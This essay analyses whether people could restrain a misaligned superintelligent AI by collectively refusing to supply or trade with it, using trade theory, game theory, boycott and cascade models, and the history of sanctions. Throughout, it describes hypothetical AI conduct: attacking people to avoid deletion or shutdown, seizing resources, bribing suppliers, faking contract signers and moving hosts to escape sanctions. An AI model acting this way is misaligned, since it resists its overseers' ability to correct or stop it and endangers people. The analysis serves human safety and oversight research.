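In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses two imaginary countries to illustrate the principle, then argues that it won't save anyone. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries get the same food for less work, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

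Comparative advantage can also give the weaker side very little leverage. In this example, if Sylvania stopped trading, Freedonia would have to work one extra hour and Sylvania five. The principle implies that both sides gain something from trade, but the stronger side's gain may be too small for it to fear losing.

Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, adds that a seller must also be the cheapest source to make a sale. He imagines trying to get $77 from a billionaire for one cookie. Even if the cookie is worth $77 to the billionaire, he won't pay that much when a shop sells the same thing for less. Likewise, if technicians repair a server for $100 and a robot could do it for $110, a strike costs the AI $10 per repair, however valuable the server is.

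Yudkowsky's main objection to the hotdog arithmetic is that it assumes the workers survive. People need food, land and sunlight, and a superintelligence might produce more with those resources than people would produce for it. In that case, it would gain more by taking the resources than by trading. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, for whom the land could be worth more than anything its inhabitants would sell. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but, as *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues, it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on.

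Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept that human labour could lose its value, but think this might take much longer than people expect. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it can't use the computing that steers a repair robot to find primes, so it gains by hiring people to look after its servers. People don't need AI chips to stay alive, so employing them uses little of what the AI lacks. If it is short of energy, however, people use up what it needs, and it would do better to repair its own servers and take the energy people use.

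The hopeful view therefore depends on which resources an AI lacks. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) relies on scarce computing power to make machines specialise, leaving people the work that needs judgement, improvisation or physical presence. If that is right, it matters what people withhold from an AI. A chip embargo would keep computing scarce and human help valuable. Restricting an AI's electricity without shutting it down could instead make it compete with people for energy.

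### Horses and ants

Horses, which Sotala and Yampolskiy cited against relying on trade, are the usual counterexample. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) raised the question and quoted an account of how farmers sold many draught horses for meat once they had tractors. In the autumn of 1872, an influenza epidemic acted much like a strike by making most of the horses in North American cities too ill to work. Deliveries and streetcars stopped, and when a great fire broke out in Boston that November, firemen had to drag their engines by hand. The same epidemic eighty years later would barely have disturbed the city, because it no longer relied on horses.

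Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, thinks people are in a better position than horses were. Engines could replace horses almost completely, but he doesn't expect AI to be such a close substitute for people. People can also become more productive by using new technology, which horses couldn't do. And people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things other people make. This last reason only holds for AI that stays under its owners' control, because an autonomous AI's profits would go towards its own goals.

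Another common analogy is that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, replies that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, chasing off other insects or mending cracks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and she guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire them. For that they might keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. People can't make this bargain because they have no way to explain it to the ants.

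An AI could tell people what it wanted from them, and people could tell it what they would stop doing and what would make them start again. That removes one obstacle to a strike. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans, though she thinks humans might keep odd jobs for a long time.

An AI might not trade with people even if they were useful to it and could communicate with it. People train and reward dogs, but they also own them, breed them to be obedient and often kill those that bite. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but still forced them to work. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave humanity, and argues that it would keep its slaves healthy, fed and educated if that made them produce more. That may be true, but his credit game assumes that people can decide how much to produce. An AI that could force them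 to work wouldn't have to pay in advance.

### Whether refusal provokes conflict

A refusal could also make an AI more dangerous by giving it a reason to fight. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is the best reason either side has for keeping the peace. They start from the present legal position, in which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. A misaligned AI that understands this expects to lose everything it is trying to achieve. Each side can then attack the other or leave it alone:

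| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

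Salib and Goldstein count anything people do to keep an AI from pursuing its goals, including shutting it down, as an attack. In their model, a boycott meant to cut off an autonomous AI's resources is therefore an attack even if nobody uses force. For the AI, having everyone refuse to power it would be little different from being switched off.

Salib and Goldstein expect their proposed contract and property rights for AIs to get humans and AIs out of the prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to fight would be worthless, since the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine, and neither side has to risk everything on a single deal. In the model, each deal gives each side 3, and they can keep making deals indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won with a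 surprise attack. Peace is then better than war for each side if it expects the other to keep the peace, but if the AI expects people to attack, its best move is still to attack.

The calculation is very sensitive to how long trade will last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were necessary. But if the AI discounts each successive deal by a tenth of 1 per cent, all its future deals together are worth only about 3,000 to it, and no number of deals will raise that to 5,000. The risk of a boycott has the same effect. If there is a one in a thousand chance after each deal that people will stop trading for good, the AI can expect about a thousand deals, worth 3,000, and would do better to attack.

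Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs for illustration, so the exact thresholds are not meaningful. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, including some in which peace is possible even without trade. But within their model, either a permanent refusal to trade or the expectation of one removes the AI's reason for peace.

A refusal that the AI can avoid or end by behaving well gives it a reason to do so. Salib and Goldstein rely on this incentive themselves. Once an AI profits from trade, courts can fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business, as they might bar a dishonest lawyer from practising, and can fit the penalty to the offence. The AI then has a reason to obey, because attacking would put its profits at risk. People who want to change an AI's conduct should therefore say exactly what would end the refusal, and then keep their word. They can't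 honestly make that offer if they want to shut the AI down for good.

Even conditional refusals can lead to war if the terms are too harsh. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off its supply of American oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America and had perhaps two years' worth in storage. It might have recovered the supply by withdrawing from China, but its leaders refused. They decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while they still had fuel, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering. An AI with a large stock of chips and no prospect of buying more would have a similar reason to act quickly.

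The inputs an AI needs from people also limit its ability to fight them. An AI that would stop working within weeks of a general breakdown gains little by causing one, so people can refuse to serve it fairly safely, at least if it can't do much damage before it stops working. Refusal is most dangerous later, when the AI could survive a war but would still lose a lot from a boycott.

The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from human conflicts. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment in Israel, people randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war also find that countries that depend on each other economically fight less. These findings make the argument plausible, but they concern people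 who stayed about equally capable and could not copy themselves or learn to do without the other side.

An AI might also use its earnings from trade to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared people, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without supervision, buy weapons or seek political influence, and would punish violations severely even if they had not yet done harm. They reason that a misaligned AI without rights would attack at once, so giving it rights would at worst delay the conflict. But a delay is valuable only if people use it to become safer. If the AI gains strength faster than people do, they would have been better off refusing to trade while it still needed them.

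## Getting enough people and firms to refuse

Unlike the single player in Thompson's games, real people and firms would each bear the full burden of their own refusal but share the benefit with everybody. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that, for this reason, large groups often fail to do things all their members want done.

### A thousand suppliers

Suppose that 1,000 people supply a dangerous AI, and that it will stop if 600 of them refuse. Each person who refuses loses 10, perhaps in wages. Stopping the AI is worth 100 to each of the 1,000, including those who kept supplying it. If 600 people refuse, they lose 6,000 in total, and stopping the AI is worth 100,000 to the whole group.

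One person's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 599 of the other 999 refuse. If fewer do, the AI keeps running and the refuser has lost 10 for nothing. If more do, the AI stops anyway and the refuser could have kept the money. A self-interested person will therefore refuse only if the chance of being decisive is above 10 per cent, because they lose 10 by refusing and gain 100 if the AI stops.

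The chance of being decisive is usually far lower. The most favourable case is when each of the others refuses independently with probability 0.6, so that about 599 refuse on average. But the actual number is typically about 15 higher or lower, so the chance of exactly 599 is only about 2.6 per cent. Refusing then brings an average gain of 2.6 against a loss of 10. Somebody who has no idea what the others will do, and thinks every number from 0 to 999 equally likely, has a one in a thousand chance of being decisive and an average gain of 0.1.

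This game has more than one equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. One is that nobody refuses, because a lone refuser would achieve nothing. Another is that exactly 600 refuse, because any of them who gave up would save 10 but lose 100, and the other 400 have no reason to join. So self-interested people could in principle stop the AI if they all knew which 600 would refuse.

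That second equilibrium can survive only a little uncertainty. If each refuser has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out, a group of 608 can still hold together, because each member has a slightly more than 10 per cent chance of being decisive. If the chance of dropping out is 3 per cent, no group of any size can hold together, because nobody's chance of being decisive reaches 10 per cent. People would have to predict the turnout to within roughly four in 600, which no boycott organiser can do.

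People join strikes and boycotts more often than the model predicts. Some refuse out of anger or duty, and if the satisfaction of doing so is worth 10 to them, they are no worse off for refusing. Olson also stressed rewards and penalties that apply to individuals, such as strike pay for those who walk out. The people of County Mayo could see who was working in Captain Boycott's fields and could shun them too. A company that secretly rents computers to an AI from another country has no neighbours who can see what it is doing and shun it.

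Free riding is also less of a problem when one participant would gain a lot from stopping the AI. A company that would gain 7,000 could pay 600 people 11 each to refuse and still be 400 ahead. A government or a rich firm might do this where many small suppliers would not.

### How many people the AI can do without

The participation threshold depends on how few people the AI can manage with. If N people can do the work and the AI needs m of them, it stops when fewer than m are still willing, so at least N − m + 1 must refuse. The AI in the example needs 401 of its 1,000 suppliers, so at least 600 must refuse.

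As m shrinks, the number of people who must refuse rises towards the whole population. It also becomes cheaper for the AI to pay people to break the boycott. Suppose that one person would work for the AI for a wage of 1, another for 2, and so on up to 1,000. The AI can't tell which wage each person would accept, so it offers everyone the same one. To hire m people it must offer a wage of m, so it pays m × m in total.

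| People the AI needs (m) | People who must refuse | Wage the AI must offer | Its total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 600 | 401 | 160,801 |
| 100 | 901 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 991 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

An AI that needs 401 people has to spend more than 100,000, the amount that stopping it would be worth to everyone, but an AI that needs ten people spends only 100. The refusers could set up a fund to pay people to refuse, but if they can't tell who is tempted either, they have to pay all 991. Each extra unit they offer per person then costs the fund 991, while the AI can match it by paying its ten workers 10 more in total.

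An AI may find enough helpers even if nearly everyone is hostile to it. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so if one in a thousand would work for the AI whatever it had done, it would have 5 million potential workers. That is fewer than the tens of millions that Cotra guesses AI needs today, but far more than the hundreds or thousands she thinks it may need later.

The formula assumes that everybody can do the same work. An AI that depends on several kinds of worker stops when it runs short of any one of them, so the group that matters most is the one where the fewest refusals would cause a shortage. In an invented example, an AI needs 2,000 of the 5,000 engineers who can service a certain machine and 50,000 of the 10 million people who can lay cables. It would stop if 3,001 engineers refused to work, but a strike by cable-layers would need 9,950,001 of them. An organiser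 should therefore start with the engineers, and an AI that wants to protect itself by training replacements should start by replacing them.

### Bribes that cost nothing

An AI, or the company that owns it, might not have to pay any defectors. In the original example, suppose it promises everyone: "If you keep supplying me, and your refusal would have been the one that stopped me, I will pay you 91." Someone whose refusal would be decisive gets 90 by refusing (100 from success minus the cost of 10) and 91 by continuing to supply the AI. Someone whose refusal would make no difference saves 10 by not refusing. Each person therefore does better to keep supplying the AI, whatever the others do. If everyone does so, no single refusal would have been decisive, and the AI owes nothing.

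People would have to believe the AI's promise. If exactly 599 refused, any one of the other 401 could have changed the outcome by refusing, and the AI would owe them 36,491 in total. It therefore needs to look rich and reliable, though it may never have to pay. A law against accepting such offers would help, but the boycott would then no longer be purely voluntary.

Ordinary commercial offers can work in a similar way, even if nobody plans them as bribes. When customers leave a service, its owner can cut the price or raise usage limits for those who remain, so each departure makes staying slightly more attractive.

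### Cascades

In the examples so far, people decide without seeing what anyone else does. Real strikers watch each other, and striking becomes safer as more people join because an employer can't easily dismiss everybody. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the share of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves. Granovetter expects teachers without secure jobs to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers.

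Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a radical crowd in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

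If a share r of the group has joined so far, the share that will have joined at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when F(r) equals r. Small differences in how thresholds are spread can greatly change where it stops. If 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve averaging 25, the number who end up rioting rises gradually to only about six as the spread (standard deviation) grows to roughly 12.2. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone riots. An organiser who knew only the average level of support for a boycott could not tell which outcome to expect.

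Luck matters as well. Granovetter imagines a city whose inhabitants have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and draws random crowds of 100 from it. A crowd has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody who will go first, and a further 14 per cent chance of including exactly one such person but nobody willing to go second. More than half therefore produce at most one rioter.

Friends who join can push a person past their threshold. Granovetter describes somebody with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd where 48 out of 100 are rioting. If this person knows 20 people in the crowd, of whom 15 are rioting, and counts each friend twice, 63 out of 120 seem to have joined, which is 52.5 per cent and enough to bring this person in. But in his team's simulations, friendships rarely got the stalled riot beyond five or ten people, and they often broke up the one that would otherwise have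 drawn in everybody.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that cascades may be less fragile than this. Small changes in a group's make-up mattered less when they let individuals behave slightly at random, presumably because someone occasionally joins early and fills the gap. They also point out that a group that badly wants to act can wait forever for somebody to start, while a group with thresholds from 0 to 99 mobilises completely, even though its average member is much less interested.

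The early steps of a refusal to deal with an AI are likely to be the hardest. The first engineer to resign may lose a career, and the first hospital to disconnect its system has to manage without it while neighbouring hospitals keep using theirs. Very few people may be willing to be the tenth to refuse, even if plenty would be willing to be the thousandth. An AI that could identify those few would need to win over only them. In Granovetter's first crowd, keeping out the one person with a threshold of 1 also keeps out 98 others.

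In a cascade, people become more willing to join as the numbers grow, as Granovetter's rioters do, but free riders lose interest once the boycott looks certain to succeed. Which of these happens probably depends on what people risk or give up by joining. Workers who fear dismissal are safer in a large strike, but someone who gives up a useful service misses it just as much when a million others have given it up, unless the service is valuable mainly because other people use it.

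### Agreements that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Crowdfunding websites use the same idea when they return everyone's money if a project misses its target. In the example of 1,000 suppliers, each could sign a contract to refuse that binds nobody until 600 have signed. It changes what a person gains or loses by taking part:

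| How many others take part | Gain from refusing without a contract | Gain from signing the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 598 or fewer | −10 | 0 |
| Exactly 599 | +90 | +90 |
| 600 or more | −10 | −10 |

The contract removes the fear of refusing in vain, but someone who expects 600 others to sign still does better by not signing. If everyone signs with the same probability, signing and not signing are equally attractive when that probability is about 58 per cent. The contract then reaches 600 signatures only about one time in eight. That is a poor way to stop something dangerous, but it is better than having no contract, because self-interested people who decide independently would then all keep supplying the AI.

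Organisers could require all 1,000 to sign. Nobody can then free ride, because every signature is necessary, and signers give up nothing unless the refusal succeeds. But one person can block the agreement, so an AI has to bribe only one. The requirement makes more sense for a handful of firms. For example, each of the three largest cloud companies could agree to drop an AI as soon as the other two signed, although competitors who jointly refuse to serve a customer may be breaking competition law.

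The promise also has to be binding once it takes effect, or people will sign and then carry on as before. Each signer could leave a deposit of 20 with a third party and forfeit it if caught supplying the AI. Refusing costs 10, so most would keep the promise rather than lose the deposit. The organisers would still have to catch those who cheat and check that the signers are real. If an AI added a few hundred invented people to the list, the contract could come into force with too few real refusers for it to work, and they would each lose 10 without stopping the AI.

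### What people would pay for everyone to quit

Social media provides the best experimental evidence that people may use a product and still wish everybody would stop. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 1,000 students at American colleges and asked them about deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. The students' answers could affect what they were paid, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

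The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much students would need if all the participating students at their college were being asked to deactivate for payment. Finally, students chose between money and having all the participants' accounts deactivated, including their own, which showed whether they would pay for this or want compensation. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the college, a condition much like that of an assurance contract.

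*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives final figures for TikTok of $55, the average amount users wanted to quit alone, and $39, the average they wanted to quit when fewer people on campus were using it. Users would have paid an average of $24 to have everybody on campus quit, themselves included. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, that average rose to $43. According to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a blog post about the research, 60 per cent of TikTok users were worse off because the app existed.

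Users stayed mainly because they feared missing out on what others were doing. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can happily ignore while their friends use them, and students still wanted compensation for a mass deactivation. So the TikTok result doesn't seem to come from how the questions were asked or a general dislike of technology companies.

A campaigner who asks TikTok users one by one to quit will probably conclude that they love it, even though the same users might welcome an arrangement that removed everybody at once. But an agreement to quit together would probably also need some way to keep people from going back. Even with fewer people left on the app, the average user still wanted $39 to stay off it. That smaller network still included people outside the college and students who hadn't taken part, so the temptation to return would be weaker if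 the app were truly empty.

It is also unclear how far this applies to AI. TikTok is worth little without other users, but a chatbot can draft a letter even if no one else uses it. People might instead fear that giving up AI would leave them behind those who keep it, and a second group of researchers looked for this fear.

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The parents gave a separate answer for each of four cases, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their area used AI. They offered over 60 per cent more when 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 per cent did. In further experiments, the researchers found no sign that parents took other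 families' use as evidence that AI was good, so the pressure to keep up seems a better explanation.

The researchers also told some of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI freely scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI, but in the main experiment they were willing to pay almost the same amount for it as parents who hadn't heard the warning. They were more likely to favour a ban, with 57 per cent preferring that no student used AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents. When the researchers left out a reminder of AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but the effect was still fairly small.

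This suggests that publicising the danger of an AI may not start a boycott. Parents who believed the warning wanted a rule for everybody but kept buying. However, the danger was only to a child's mathematics, and people might react differently to a system that threatened their lives. About half of those who started the survey failed a question about how the payments worked and had to drop out, so the remaining parents may not be typical.

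Many users might give up AI chatbots on their own for a small sum. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would go without all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average sum needed was $124.50, but the median was only about $11, up from about $3 in July 2025. Twelve per cent of respondents turned down even $500. These were hypothetical choices, and people may not have been thinking of the AI built into search engines and customer service.

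Half of the users would therefore lose very little by joining a month's boycott. But this half mostly excludes people who use AI often or for work, who value it more and whose custom is probably worth more to its owners. Even a loss of $11 is too much for a self-interested person in so large a group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that 115 million American adults use these tools. Suppose that 60 per cent of them must refuse, and that a user thinks the actual share is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 70 per cent. There are then 23 million possible totals, and the user's refusal is decisive in only one of them. Success would have to be worth about $250 million to the user to justify giving up $11.

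### Firms that can't afford to abstain

A firm that stops using AI while its competitors carry on may lose far more than $11. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which every firm automates even though each can see that this will hurt them all. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, and some of that money would have gone to the industry that dismissed them.

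In a made-up example, ten identical firms can each save 60 by replacing their workers with AI. If one firm does this, its dismissed workers spend 80 less on the industry's products, and all ten firms share that loss equally. The firm that automates is therefore 52 better off, and each of its nine competitors is 8 worse off.

| How many of the other nine automate | Result for a firm that abstains | Result for a firm that automates |
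|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +52 |
| Five | −40 | +12 |
| All nine | −72 | −20 |

A firm is 52 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. So all ten automate and end up with −20 each, when they could have had 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and foreseeing the outcome doesn't help the firms avoid it. A firm that abstains still loses sales because its competitors' automation has made customers poorer, and it gives up the savings as well.

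In the full model, automation becomes harder as a firm extends it to more tasks, so firms stop short of replacing all their workers, but they still automate too much. With one set of plausible values and many competitors, they automate at twice the rate that would be best for the firms themselves. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Better AI also makes it worse, because a firm that produces more with it can take customers from its rivals. A monopolist would bear all the lost spending, so it would automate the right amount.

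Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that if only some firms agree to hold back, their coalition automates less than firms acting separately but always more than would be best for the industry, because it ignores the harm to non-members. In the ten-firm example, at least eight firms must abstain for the agreement to benefit its members. If eight abstain and two automate, the abstainers get −16 each, slightly better than the −20 they would get if everyone automated. If only seven abstain, they get −24 each and would do better to automate too.

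The two firms outside such an agreement would get +44 each, so every firm would prefer to be outside. An assurance contract might still keep the eight from leaving. If it lapsed as soon as anyone left, every firm would then automate, and the firm that left would get −20 instead of −16. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that competitors can't easily observe how much of a firm's work AI does. Firms also can't readily undo their investments in automation, so punishing a cheat after discovering it might achieve little. And avoiding a loss of 4 is a weak reason to keep the agreement when cheating in secret brings 52.

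The model is about lost wages, but a shared danger would work in much the same way. If each firm that used an AI made a disaster slightly more likely, it would get all of its own savings and bear only part of the risk. However, much of the harm would fall on people outside the industry, whom a monopolist would have no commercial reason to consider. So the finding that a monopolist holds back is less reassuring for dangerous AI than for jobs.

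Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in the economy that AI could expose, since job losses have not yet been large enough to show it clearly. The trap also depends on dismissed workers losing income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their extra spending would benefit every firm, and the model would predict that firms automate too little. Even then, each firm would be under pressure to keep up with its competitors, and this pressure is the main obstacle to a boycott by businesses.

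They propose taxing each automated task by the amount of harm it does to other firms. In the ten-firm example the tax is 72, which turns a gain of 52 into a loss of 20. Each firm then abstains for its own benefit, without having to trust the other nine. A government that wanted firms to stop using a dangerous AI could set the tax higher or forbid the AI's use, although firms might move the work to a country that did neither.

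## Keeping a refusal in force across countries

A ban in one country leaves an AI free to deal with all the others. To prevent this, governments would have to turn scattered boycotts into sanctions that cover most of the world economy. They would need a shared rule about what to refuse, a way to identify the AI, monitoring, penalties for suppliers who break the rule, and compensation for those who lose most from the sanctions.

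### From boycotts to sanctions

A rule against all dealings with an AI would shut down any hospital that runs on it, so governments would probably forbid only some dealings. Suppliers would then look for dealings the rule still allowed. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it set limits on performance, and Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. Washington closed the gap a year later, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

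Governments also have to refuse the same things to the same targets. Sabatini and Isard (2025) report that coordination on sanctions has improved but still has gaps, both among the bodies that impose sanctions and between those bodies and private firms. They propose a regular review, perhaps once a year, that would also include governments that share the goal but haven't imposed sanctions. Governments would need a much faster process for an AI that can move to another host in an afternoon.

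Penalties have to outweigh what a supplier can earn by cheating. Suppose a company makes 10 by secretly serving the AI, and inspectors catch one cheat in twenty. The fine must then be more than 200 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the AI raises its offer until the company makes 50, the fine must be more than 1,000. A small company may not own that much and can go bankrupt instead of paying, which is one reason governments also threaten prison. Better monitoring greatly reduces the fine needed. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a fine just above 20 would deter the first company.

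A refusal doesn't bind suppliers in countries that haven't joined it. To reach them, governments sometimes use secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms for dealing with the target, usually by cutting them off from the sanctioning country's banks or customers. This can work when a firm needs that access more than the forbidden trade. But Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study of sanctions since the First World War, warn that attempts to force other countries to cooperate seldom go well.

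Compensation is the part that governments most often neglect. The United Nations Charter lets a country that suffers unusual losses from UN sanctions consult the Security Council, but doesn't entitle it to compensation. Governments tend to secure participation by granting exemptions instead. When the European Union banned most imports of Russian oil in 2022, it won Hungary's support by exempting oil delivered by pipeline. A similar exemption for an AI's largest host country could defeat the purpose of the sanctions.

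### What sanctions on countries have achieved

Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 attempts to change a country's conduct through sanctions between 1914 and 2000, and counted 70 of them, or 34 per cent, as successes. They gave each attempt two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted 9 or more out of 16 as a success. They say a score of 9 means "a modest contribution to a goal that was partly realized".

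The success rate depends on the goal. About half of the attempts at modest changes, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded. The rate was 31 per cent for changing a government and 21 per cent for stopping a minor military adventure. Ordering an AI to shut down is more like demanding that a government give up power than asking it to free a prisoner.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) rechecked the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases. He concluded that force, used directly or indirectly, had settled 18 of them. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions, 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, about 4 per cent of all the cases. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still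 Do Not Work*. They differ largely because Pape asks what sanctions achieve on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues give sanctions credit for helping, even when military force contributed more.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset of 1,412 cases, including threats that governments never carried out. The loosest way of counting successes gives roughly twice the success rate of the strictest.

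| Who counted | Cases | What they count as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 | Sanctions helped to achieve at least part of the goal | 34% |
| Pape | 115 | The target gave in to sanctions without force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | All 1,412 | The target gave in, partly or fully | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,024 with known outcomes | The same | 38% |
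| Morgan and colleagues | 1,024 with known outcomes | The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 56% |

On the loosest definition, 45 per cent of the successes came before any sanctions took effect. This suggests that studies of only imposed sanctions miss many cases where a threat was enough. But nearly half the cases in the dataset are trade disputes, and a government that gives in over a tariff risks much less than a government that gives up power or an AI that lets people switch it off.

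Findings from the two datasets seem to conflict on whether allies help. Morgan and colleagues find that 51 per cent of sanctions by several countries succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of those by one country. Hufbauer and colleagues find no average difference in international cooperation between successful and failed sanctions. They point out that countries seek allies mainly when the goal is ambitious, so cooperation often accompanies the hardest cases. Successful attempts to weaken an enemy's military or force other major changes of policy did have more cooperation than failed ones.

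The target received outside help in 23 per cent of failed sanctions episodes and only 11 per cent of successful ones. A long episode also helps the target, because it has more time to look for new suppliers and allies. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones 8.4. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, but they admit that a broad coalition takes time to assemble. Governments facing an AI would have the same dilemma, and probably less time to assemble a coalition.

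### Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many firms left the Russian market before any law required them to. By July, researchers at Yale had counted more than 1,000 companies that had withdrawn or pulled out investments, some because of sanctions and others in protest. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business, which had provided about 4 per cent of each company's revenue. Shell bought a cargo of discounted Russian oil that March, but after a public outcry it promised to spend the profits on aid for Ukraine. Still, 47 of the world's 200 largest companies had not left Russia that summer.

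The card companies' departure did less damage than it might have, because a milder refusal under the 2014 sanctions had given Russia a reason to prepare and eight years to do it. Russia had built its own payment network after those sanctions, so people could still pay with their old cards inside the country.

Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, used trade figures up to 2023 and estimated that the new sanctions cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with other countries. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effect, and British and Japanese ones the smallest. Within the European Union, whose members all apply the same basic measures, the effect was large for Sweden, Poland and the Czech Republic and small for Malta, Estonia and Latvia. Poland had added bans of its own, but the spread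 suggests that countries under a common rule don't all refuse trade to the same extent.

No country in South America, Africa or the Middle East imposed sanctions on Russia. Yalcin and colleagues use a statistical model that accounts for the business any trade barrier diverts elsewhere. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew more than the model would predict, so they infer that direct trade with those countries had become cheaper. They think this may have offset Russia's losses and could even have left it better off, though they warn that their estimates are relative and that wartime trade figures are unreliable.

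The sanctions therefore gave countries that hadn't joined a chance to win business. An AI looking for computing power would offer them the same chance.

### How an AI differs from a country

An AI may be easier to cut off than a country. Pape gives three main reasons why governments withstand sanctions: nationalism makes people willing to suffer, capable officials find substitutes for missing goods, and rulers shift the hardship onto groups with little power. An AI could look for substitutes, but it has no nation to rally and no poor citizens to bear the hardship for it. Sanctions also rarely do much damage. Excluding Iraq, where the losses were extreme, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, whereas cutting all power to a data centre stops all its output.

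Pape also separates sanctions, which are meant to change a government's mind, from economic warfare, which is meant to reduce what an enemy can do. Cutting off an autonomous AI's inputs would be closer to economic warfare, so his count of 5 successes in 115 cases may be weak evidence of whether it would work. The closest category in Hufbauer and colleagues' work is attempts to weaken an adversary's military, which succeeded in 9 of 29 cases. These include both world wars, in which blockades supported enormous armies.

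In other respects a country is easier to sanction than an AI, because it can't move, copy itself or pass as a different country. Sanctioning countries can also usually do without their target. In the median case, their economy is about 105 times as large as the target's. But people who have handed their banks and hospitals over to an AI would be trying to sanction something they rely on every day.

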